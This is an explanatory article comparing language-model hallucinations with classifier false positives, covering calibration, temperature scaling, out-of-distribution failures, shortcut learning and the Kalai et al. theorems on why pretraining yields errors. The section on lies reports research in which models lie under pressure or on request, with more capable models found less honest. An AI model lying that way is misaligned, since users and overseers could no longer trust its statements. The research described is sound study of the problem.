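# Hallucination and false positives in machine learning classifiers and language models

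## What do hallucinations and false positives have in common?

Hallucinations and false positives are both errors, and often nothing in the output indicates that it might be wrong. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, presents as fact. A false positive is a classifier's report of something that is not there. Classifiers do the narrower job of sorting inputs into categories, such as emails into spam and not spam, X-rays into healthy and diseased, or video frames into armed and unarmed.

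*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 11 November 2025 in which three chatbots were asked what the acronym PGGB stands for. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, Claude said it was an investment fund that trades on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked for context or admitted ignorance. A diagram in the paper suggests that either "Production Guild of Great Britain" or "I don't know" would have been acceptable.

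A false positive occurred outside an American high school in 2025, when software that searches security camera footage for firearms marked a snack packet in a student's hand as a gun and alerted the staff.

### How a classifier reaches a label

A weapon-detection classifier gives each video frame a score, usually between 0 and 1, that reflects how closely the frame resembles the examples of "weapon" in its training data. An operator sets a threshold, say 0.6. Frames that score above it get the label "weapon" and raise an alarm, and the rest get the label "no weapon". The scores come from training, but the operator chooses the threshold by deciding how many false alarms to accept in return for fewer misses. Lowering the threshold catches more guns but also mistakes more harmless objects, such as umbrellas, for weapons. Unless the scores completely separate armed from unarmed frames, no threshold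 eliminates both errors.

Suppose that 1,000 bags go through a scanner and that 100 of them hold a weapon.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon in the bag | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| No weapon in the bag | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all bags that hold a weapon, 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of weapons that the scanner catches, 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless bags that set off an alarm, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 90 of 135, or about 67%.

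People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of alarms that are false. Here the false positive rate is 5%, but a third of the alarms are false, because the first figure divides the 45 false alarms by the number of harmless bags and the second divides them by the number of alarms. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, also depends on the base rate, so it would fall if weapons were rarer, even with the same scanner.

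### How a language model produces text

A language model computes scores too, but for words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every "token", a word or a fragment of one). The software picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its words, each taken in the context of the words before it:

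$$p(w_1 w_2 \ldots w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model completing the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on". In thousands of other biographies, a date follows "was born on", so the model gives dates as a group a high probability. If Kalai's birthday is missing from the training text, nothing there favours the right date over the other 364. The model still outputs a date, and the sentence is as well formed as a true one. The basic procedure does not include checking the date against birth records.

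The probabilities come from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which developers adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions of the next word in a very large body of text. After pretraining alone, the model simply continues text, and it may well follow a question with another question. The later stages, called post-training, turn it into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations, collect ratings of its answers from people or other models, and reward the kinds of output that rate well. Post-training can make "I don't know" a more or less likely output, depending on what the developers reward.

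### Kinds of hallucination

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the modern sense of "hallucination" to 2019 work on translation systems whose output had nothing to do with the sentence they were translating. Researchers have since used the word for several different failures.

A model can contradict the text it was given, which researchers call an intrinsic hallucination. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a news article reports that a company took in $2.1 billion in a quarter and missed the analysts' forecast of $2.3 billion, but the model writes in its summary that the company exceeded expectations. Anyone can catch this error by comparing the summary with the article.

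A model can also contradict real-world facts. For example, it might say that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, when the winner was Jon Fosse. The user has supplied no text to check the answer against, so a reader who doesn't already know the winner has to look it up.

Language models also invent sources, such as court cases, papers or web pages. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested for these with 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming. Outside programming, they instructed the models to cite a source for every factual claim, and an automated judge then searched for each source and read it. For programming, they looked for equivalent faults, such as a command to install a software package that does not exist.

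The hardest citation error to spot is a real source cited for a claim it does not support. The judge caught one claim that cited the paper behind SimpleQA, a well-known set of short factual questions, as evidence that the set covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper is real, but it requires answers that do not change over time. A reader who checks only that the paper exists will miss the error. This error is also more common than a faulty reference. On the research questions, GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode, without web search, gave a faulty reference for 28.1% of its claims and content that did not match the source for 73.8%. The two figures overlap because an invented source cannot support anything. Web search cut faulty references to 6.4% but unsupported content only to 51.6%.

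Sorting errors into these kinds requires deciding what counts as the truth. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. It answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would call that a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while one who studies general question answering would call it correct. Liu and colleagues propose specifying, for every test, which body of facts counts as true, how much of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. A hallucination is then any claim in the output that is false by that standard.

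*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the user's input or with the training data, and treats plain factual error as a separate problem. If a model whose training text ends in September 2023 answers that the most recent Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo, it is out of date but has not hallucinated by this definition. It has hallucinated under the scheme of Liu and colleagues, which uses today's facts as the standard. Under the *HalluLens* definition, even a factually correct answer can be a hallucination. If a model is given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and is asked where the document says they were, "Paris" is the true location of the Games but a hallucination, because it contradicts the document.

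Outdated answers and invented ones are worth separating because fresher data corrects the former but does little for the latter. Fan and colleagues accept much the same definition, but they point out that outsiders seldom know what a model's training data contained, so they check citations instead. Two published "hallucination rates" may therefore measure different things.

### Lies, slips and bad searches

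Lying can be distinguished from hallucination by checking how the model answers when it has no reason to say something false. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the speaker believes and is meant to make the listener accept it. Whether language models have beliefs is contentious, so the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it towards a falsehood stands in for its belief. The researchers first question the model in a situation where a false answer would serve some goal, then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms. A model has lied if it answers correctly when asked neutrally but wrongly under pressure, and is merely inaccurate if it gives the same wrong answer in both settings.

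Inaccuracy and dishonesty can vary separately. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match in order) but less honest (−0.60). In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to lie about questions that it normally got right. When they switched off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, false answers fell to about the model's ordinary error rate. So these lies depended on a few components that were not needed to produce the ordinary errors. This evidence covers only lies on request in one small model, and lies told without instruction may work differently.

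Researchers agree less about whether reasoning errors count as hallucinations. Fan and colleagues say they don't, and describe a model that outputs 1 + 1 = 3 as reasoning badly rather than hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues include at least some reasoning errors, such as the claim that "SPELL" has three Ls, which they attribute to models processing text as tokens rather than letters.

Fan and colleagues also exclude retrieval errors, in which a search tool attached to the model fetches the wrong documents. A retrieval error and a hallucination may give the user the same false answer, but a better search tool would fix only the retrieval error.

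Researchers also disagree about whether hedged errors count as hallucinations. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) would reserve the word for errors that the model states without a hedge, because a hedge at least warns the reader. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four reported having done so in their own work.

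Liu and colleagues exclude a different set of cases, those in which a model has some internal sign of uncertainty but its training pushes it to sound sure. This exclusion would remove much of what Kalai and colleagues are trying to explain. It is also hard to apply, because the formal test that Liu and colleagues propose checks only whether the output contains a false claim, not how the claim arose.

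### The word itself

Many people dislike the term "hallucination", which has stuck mostly because it is already in common use. In medicine a hallucination is a perception without an object, but a language model completing a sentence perceives nothing. The computer scientist Mary Shaw has complained that the word humanises software and makes plain errors sound like quirks. Some prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for false stories that fill a gap in memory without any intent to deceive. This avoids the reference to perception but still compares the model to a patient, and people disagree about what it covers. Kim and colleagues reserve it for errors that survive every rephrasing of the question. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* applies it to arbitrary answers that change from one attempt to the next, like the three different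 wrong titles that a chatbot gave for Kalai's doctoral dissertation in an example from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue for "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth. Their term has the merit of describing the process, but that process is the same for true and false sentences, so the term does not help a user who needs a name for the false ones.

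### Accepting what should be rejected

Whatever it is called, a hallucination has the same structure as a false positive. In both cases, a system scores a candidate, such as the label "weapon" for a snack packet or the sentence "PGGB stands for Perfect Guard Group Buy", and accepts it when it should have rejected it. Kalai and colleagues formalize this similarity by proving that a model whose probabilities separate valid statements from invalid ones poorly must also produce errors when it writes. Both kinds of system can also make the opposite error of rejecting a correct candidate. For example, a scanner can miss a gun, and a chatbot can reply "I don't know" to a question that it would have got right.

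The similarity between hallucinations and false positives is limited, because the chance of guessing correctly depends on the number of possible answers. A weapon detector chooses between two labels, so a coin toss would be right about half the time. A language model asked for an unfamiliar birthday has 365 dates to choose from, so a blind guess will almost certainly be wrong.

The two systems also differ in whether they can decline to answer. An ordinary classifier must assign one of its labels to every input, even a badly blurred frame, unless its designers add a "reject" option that passes doubtful cases to a person. C. K. Chow worked out the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. A language model doesn't need this addition, because it can already produce the sentence "I don't know". Declining to answer is called abstention, and each of the three chatbots could have abstained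 on PGGB.

Whether a model should abstain depends on how likely its answer is to be right, so it needs reliable probabilities to decide. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

Calibration alone does not make predictions useful or accurate. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day may be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts do not help anyone tell which days will be wet. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could give only wrong answers and still have no calibration error if it assigned 0% confidence to each. Calibration also does not prevent hallucination in a model that never abstains. If such a model is calibrated, assigns a 20% probability to each of a thousand answers, and states them all as fact, about 800 will be false.

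## Why are classifiers wrong with high confidence?

Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which pass an input such as a photograph through many layers of weighted sums and end with one raw score for each label. Raw scores can be any size, so a formula called softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. If $z_k$ is the raw score for label $k$ and there are $K$ labels, the softmax value for that label is

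$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier outputs the label with the largest value, and that value is its confidence. It looks like a probability, but it only reflects how far the top score lies above the others, and the gaps between scores can widen without the classifier becoming any more accurate. Suppose a scanner sorts objects into guns, umbrellas and phones, and gives one object raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. Multiplying the scores by a constant changes the confidence a great deal:

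| Raw scores | Gun | Umbrella | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 4, 2, 0 (doubled) | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 6, 3, 0 (tripled) | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% |

The scanner labels the object "gun" in all three rows. If the object is an umbrella, all three labels are wrong, and the scanner's confidence rises with each row.

### How training inflates confidence

During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss. For one example, this is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If the object above is a gun, the loss falls from 0.41 with the original scores to 0.14 with the doubled ones and 0.05 with the tripled ones, even though the label was right from the start. A large network can label almost all of its training images correctly and still lower the loss afterward by producing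 bigger scores. A small network that gets some training images wrong can't lower its loss as much this way, because bigger scores raise the loss on those images. If the object were an umbrella, tripling the scores would raise the loss from 1.41 to 3.05.

The large network will misclassify some new images, and its confidence in those answers will be inflated too. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports this problem in a 110-layer network. Late in training, the network's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but its loss on the same images rose because its predicted probabilities became less accurate.

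### Measuring the gap and correcting it

To measure calibration, researchers group a classifier's predictions by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its labels that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

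Here $n_m$ of the $n$ predictions fall into group $m$. Take 100 invented predictions:

| Confidence range | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 60% | 11 | 55% | 5 points |
| 70–90% | 30 | 80% | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 50 | 96% | 42 | 84% | 12 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 12 = 10 percentage points. The formula drops the sign of each gap, so an underconfident classifier can have the same ECE as an overconfident one. Gaps of opposite sign can also cancel inside a group, which is one reason the ECE tends to be too low, as *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) notes.

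Temperature scaling is the usual correction. Engineers divide all the raw scores by a single number, the temperature, before applying softmax. They choose the temperature that gives the lowest loss on labelled images kept out of training. A temperature of 3 would turn the scores 6, 3 and 0 into 2, 1 and 0 and cut the confidence in the top class from 95% to 66.5%. A temperature below 1 raises confidence instead. Scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so the classifier makes the same errors as before.

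Guo and colleagues used these tools to argue that neural networks had become overconfident as they became more accurate. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a five-layer network designed in 1998 had an ECE of 4.85%, compared with 16.53% for a 110-layer network. ECE tended to be higher in networks that were deeper or wider, used batch normalization (which rescales the numbers passing between layers), or had less weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Guo and colleagues did not claim that any of these was the cause. Temperature scaling cut the 110-layer network's ECE to 1.26%, and it helped in 18 of the 19 pairings of network and dataset they tried, which included text as well as images.

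### Are newer networks still overconfident?

Many image classifiers are not prone to confident errors on images like those they trained on. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 image classifiers and found that several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. The best were vision transformers and other designs that don't use convolution, an older technique that slides small filters across an image. Larger networks within a family still tended to be slightly worse calibrated.

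*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested three newer network designs and three older ones on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The newer designs were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4%, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for an older vision transformer. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for the transformer.

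Two medical studies from July 2026 also found underconfident networks, with fitted temperatures below 1. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports an average temperature of 0.62 for two networks that classify brain scans. *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026) reports lower temperatures for networks that classify cervical cell images, about 0.25 for two transformers and 0.40 for a convolutional network. The convolutional networks in these two studies, a ResNet and a DenseNet, belong to families that Guo and colleagues had tested, so architecture can't be the whole explanation.

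Changes in training probably account for part of the reversal. Label smoothing, for example, might change the targets in a three-label problem from 100% for the correct label and 0% for the others to about 93% and 3%. Raising confidence beyond 93% then increases the loss, so training no longer keeps enlarging the scores. The mechanism that Guo and colleagues described is still sound, but it is no longer safe to assume that modern networks are overconfident.

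Underconfidence is safer for images that differ from the training data. Hekler and colleagues blurred, pixelated and otherwise corrupted the ImageNet photographs, and confidence rose relative to accuracy in all the network designs. The older networks became extremely overconfident, while the newer ones, which had started out underconfident, became better calibrated or only slightly overconfident. Recalibration could then make calibration worse. At the two most severe levels of corruption, temperature scaling raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of EVA, a newer network, by 1.8 and 3.4 points. A temperature that corrects underconfidence on clean photographs also raises confidence on corrupted ones, where accuracy has fallen sharply.

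### Inputs unlike the training data

Softmax divides a total probability of 100% among the classifier's labels, and an ordinary classifier has no label for "none of these". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that sorts cats from dogs and receives a picture of an airplane. If the airplane has a feature that distinguishes dogs from cats, the network may label it a dog with high confidence.

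Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that networks would label wrongly with high confidence. Their program made random changes to an image, kept the new version if a network gave it higher confidence for some label, and repeated the process. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the program needed fewer than 50 rounds to produce static-like images that the network labelled as each of the ten digits with 99.99% confidence. An ImageNet network was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds the median confidence was only 21.59%, although 45 of the 1,000 categories had an image above 99%. When the program drew regular patterns instead of static, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 rounds.

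Some of the patterns make sense once one knows the label. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Training rewards a network for telling categories apart, and red stitching may be enough to tell a baseball from the other 999 categories. Nguyen and colleagues also added the fooling images to the training set under a separate label. The retrained digit network recognised those images, but a new search found others that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining. These images are worst cases found by deliberate search, so they don't indicate how often a camera would capture one by accident.

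Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, a common type, always make high-confidence predictions on some inputs far from their training data. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input.

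Now take an input $x$ and multiply all its numbers by a growing factor $\alpha$. The input moves outward along a straight line. Because the regions are finite in number and convex, the line cannot keep changing regions, and beyond some point it stays in one region for good. There, the raw score for label $k$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are constants of that region. The label with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ pulls ahead of the rest, and its lead grows in proportion to $\alpha$. This is the scanner example again, with the multiplication applied to the input rather than to the scores, and the confidence approaches 100%. Temperature scaling cannot prevent it, since dividing the scores by a fixed T only means that $\alpha$ has to be larger.

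The proof requires that no two labels have identical constants $v_k$ in a region, but identical constants would hardly ever occur in a trained network. The result holds for almost every direction. The network must be piecewise linear, so the theorem does not cover the attention layers of a transformer. The most important condition in practice is that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not strictly apply to images.

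Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a network's confidence hit 99.9%, then clipped the pixel values to the valid range. On four image datasets, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still received more than 95% confidence. Training the networks to give low confidence on noise reduced that share to 3.4% or less on three of the datasets and to 50.2% on the fourth. The training did much less for real photographs from outside the categories a network had learned. A network trained on the ten categories of CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 76.4% on CIFAR-100 photographs, with or without the extra training.

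### Shortcuts and disputed labels

A classifier can also be confidently wrong about an ordinary input because it learned to rely on the wrong feature during training. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that such networks relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease and failed on images from new hospitals. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* lists text markers and artifacts at the image borders among those factors. If most of the infected patients' X-rays come from one source and most of the others from another, a marker in the corner that differs between the sources predicts the label very well. The network then gives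 a high score to X-rays with the infected group's marker, so a healthy patient's X-ray with that marker produces a confident false positive.

Classifiers can learn shortcuts that come from how people assembled the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes small networks that tried to separate positive from negative X-rays using only image sharpness or contrast. They succeeded on COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not on three collections curated by medical professionals. Other shortcuts are harder to find. *Mask of Truth* describes covering up parts of medical images to see which parts a network needs. The accuracy figures gave strong evidence of shortcuts for chest X-rays but no sign of them for glaucoma. Testing a classifier at another hospital won't always expose a shortcut either, as DeGrave and colleagues point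 out, because the same shortcut may work there too.

Labels can also make a classifier overconfident. Suppose six out of ten people would call a blurry photograph a cat and four would call it a dog. The training set records only "cat", and the loss keeps falling as the network's confidence in "cat" approaches 100%. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) tested a network trained on CIFAR-10 on versions of the photographs that people had relabelled. They let it answer only when it was most confident. The more the human labels disagreed, the less accurate those answers were.

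Temperature scaling does not fix this. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that the standard calibration methods all assume each case has one correct label. A network that reliably predicts the majority label can therefore look perfectly calibrated at 95% confidence, even on photographs where only 60% of people chose that label. Training on every annotator's label instead of only the majority label improves calibration.

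### Do the remedies work?

A reject option, which passes low-confidence cases to a person, depends more on how confidence ranks the cases than on whether the confidence values are accurate. A classifier that is right 80% of the time could in principle answer 80% of its cases without error, if all its mistakes had lower confidence than all its correct answers. Rabanser and Papernot measured how far three networks fell short of this ideal on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling lowered each network's expected calibration error (ECE) but left the shortfall almost unchanged, because it barely alters which cases rank lowest. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall most. The shortfall grew when the researchers corrupted the images or, in a cancer-detection task, took them from a different hospital system, because many of the errors then had high confidence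 and a threshold did not reject them.

Averaging several networks, known as ensembling, helps because their errors differ. If one network gives an object 95% for "gun" and another gives it 95% for "umbrella", each label averages about 49%, and the case goes to a person. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) is the broadest recent test. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 image classifiers for it. They used eight tasks with realistic changes, such as new scanners, patient populations and camera locations. Ensembles of three were better calibrated than single networks, whichever other method the researchers combined them with. Ensembles of foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data and then adapted to the task, performed best.

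Ensembles need several times as much computation as a single model, though, and they work only if their members disagree. According to *Asymmetric Duos* (2025), networks adapted from the same pretrained model tend to be too similar for averaging to help much. Roschewitz and colleagues may have avoided this problem because they had four or five different foundation models to draw on. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026), ordinary ensembles were well calibrated on most datasets but poorly calibrated on one set of pet photographs, even though they classified it accurately.

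Detecting unfamiliar inputs before the classifier labels them would address the airplane problem, but the common detectors miss many of these inputs. Many detectors treat low confidence as the sign of an unfamiliar image. Li and colleagues tested this approach with 14 ImageNet networks. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Li and colleagues argue that a better scoring rule will not solve this, since doubt about which label fits is different from doubt about whether any label fits. A classifier can have low confidence on a familiar photograph because it contains several objects, yet have high confidence on an airplane.

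Other detectors measure how far a network's internal features for an image lie from its features for the training images, but they fail when the network never learned the relevant features. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and used its features to pick out dogs. The detector scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance, because training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats.

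Adding an "anything else" label works only when the examples under that label resemble the inputs that turn up later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "anything else" examples. It rejected bottles and cans, but it often failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Training a network to be uncertain on a large set of outside images reduced its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.

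Roschewitz and colleagues got better results with a milder version that did not change the network. They added a few pictures of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the images used for setting the temperature. Single networks became better calibrated on shifted images, though sometimes worse on familiar ones. Ensembles often became worse calibrated on both.

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) reports a clearer success with photographs of diseased plants. Of the six detection methods tested, the best was fine-tuning the network with an energy score, which is computed from all the raw scores together. It caught more unfamiliar images than a softmax threshold did, with no loss of accuracy on familiar ones. This does not refute Li and colleagues, whose argument concerns classifiers that have trained only on familiar categories and may encounter anything. The makers of a plant-disease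 classifier have a better idea of what unfamiliar photographs to expect than the makers of a self-driving car.

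## Why does learning from text produce false statements?

A weapon detector trains on frames labelled as armed or unarmed, but a language model in pretraining gets only text, with nothing marked as false. Some of that text is wrong, and models do repeat popular misconceptions, but bad training data can't fully explain false statements, because Kalai and colleagues proved that a calibrated model will produce certain kinds of falsehood even if every sentence in its training data is true. Their proof, published as an OpenAI preprint in September 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026, turns the language model into a classifier and relates the model's false statements to the classifier's mistakes.

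### From writing to classifying

The classifier answers the question "Is it valid?" Each plausible text of some kind, such as a sentence that gives a named person a birthday, belongs to either a set $V$ of valid texts or a set $E$ of errors. Gibberish belongs to neither set, and "I don't know" counts as valid. Half of the test cases come from the same source as the training text, so they are all valid. The other half are errors chosen uniformly at random from $E$.

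A language model can do this task because it gives every text a probability. Kalai and colleagues label a text "valid" if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors, and "error" otherwise. The threshold is the probability that each error would have if the model spread all its probability evenly over the errors. Theorem 1 then holds for any language model:

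$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

- $\text{err}$ is the probability that a text generated by the model is an error.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of "Is it valid?" cases that the classifier labels wrongly.
- $|V|/|E|$ is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is usually tiny, because there are far more ways to be wrong than right.
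- $\delta$ is a calibration gap. Let $T$ be the set of texts above the threshold. The model generates texts in $T$ with probability $\hat{p}(T)$, real text falls in $T$ with probability $p(T)$, and $\delta$ is the difference $|\hat{p}(T) - p(T)|$.

Suppose a model has no information about one person's birthday and gives each of the 365 possible sentences a probability of 1/365. One sentence is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364, and every sentence's probability is just below it. The classifier therefore labels them all "error". It misclassifies only the true sentence, which makes up half of the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 50%. No sentence is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. By the theorem, the model's error rate is at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. Its actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

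The proof deals separately with the texts above and below the threshold.

1. An error above the threshold is a false positive. The model generates it with a probability of more than $1/|E|$, but it makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, because all the errors share half of the test equally. The model therefore generates such errors at least twice as often as they occur in the test.
2. A valid text below the threshold is a miss. Real text makes up half of the test, so twice the share of misses equals the probability that real text falls below the threshold. Call this probability $p(B)$.
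3. The model's own output falls below the threshold with a probability of at least $p(B) - \delta$, by the definition of $\delta$. Valid texts account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that, since there are at most $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest, at least $p(B) - |V|/|E| - \delta$, consists of errors.
4. Adding the errors from steps 1 and 3 gives the theorem.

### Why pretraining keeps the calibration gap small

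A model can avoid all errors if $\delta$ is large. Suppose real text always gives the birthday but the model always outputs "I don't know". The model never errs, but all of its output lies above the threshold and none of the real text does, so $\delta$ is 1 and the lower bound falls below zero.

Pretraining works against such a model because it rewards accurate prediction of real text. The training loss is the cross-entropy loss, here the average of $-\ln \hat{p}(x)$ over real texts $x$. Imagine multiplying the model's probability for every text in $T$ by a factor $s$ and then rescaling all the probabilities so that they still add up to 1. Apart from a constant, the loss becomes

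$$L(s) = -p(T)\ln s + \ln\big(s\,\hat{p}(T) + 1 - \hat{p}(T)\big)$$

Its slope at $s = 1$ is $\hat{p}(T) - p(T)$, which equals $\delta$ up to sign. If the model puts 70% of its probability on texts in $T$ but only 60% of real text falls there, shrinking those probabilities slightly would lower the loss. A model with a sizeable gap between $\hat{p}(T)$ and $p(T)$ therefore hasn't reached a minimum of the loss. The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment and that training gets close to a minimum.

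Post-training has other goals and can undo the calibration. The OpenAI preprint reprints two charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The charts support the argument only indirectly, because multiple-choice calibration differs from $\delta$.

### Facts that appear only once

Theorem 1 is informative only when valid outputs are hard to tell from invalid ones. A model can learn spelling because the same patterns recur throughout the text, but birthdays follow no pattern, so its error rate on them depends on how often it must produce a birthday that is missing from its training data.

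Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notebook. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%. *Forking* (2026) gives the exact relation behind the Good–Turing estimate. If item $y$ has probability $p_y$ and $K_1$ is the number of items that occur exactly once in $F+1$ draws, then on average

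$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[K_1]}{F+1} = \sum_y p_y(1-p_y)^F$$

The right-hand side is the expected chance that a draw gives a new item after $F$ earlier draws, because $(1-p_y)^F$ is the probability that none of them gave item $y$. The left-hand side is the expected share of draws whose item occurs only once. The two are equal because an item $y$ that occurs once could appear in any of the $F+1$ draws, each with probability $p_y(1-p_y)^F$.

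*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) applied this estimate to language models. One example is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is predicting well, but a model that makes up whole posts like this will nearly always be wrong. If half of such posts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should get about half of its own posts wrong. The 2023 paper left out questions and abstentions, which the 2025 theory adds.

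The singleton rate, written sr, is the fraction of training examples that state a fact which appears only once in the training data. Theorem 3 uses it in a simplified world where each question has one correct answer, picked at random, so no answer gives a clue to any other. Each of the $N$ training examples pairs a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

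$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, and the formula uses the smallest such number. For birthdays it is always 364. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The third term allows for chance in which facts happened to enter the training data. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the bound works out as follows:

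| Training examples | Singleton rate | Valid-answer term | Chance term | Lower bound on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20% | 0.5 points | 32.9 points | none (below zero) |
| 1 million | 20% | 0.5 points | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 20% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 18.0% |

The bound rises above zero only at about 330,000 examples. Kalai and colleagues summarize the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. That is a fair approximation for very large $N$, but with a million examples the bound is still below 10%.

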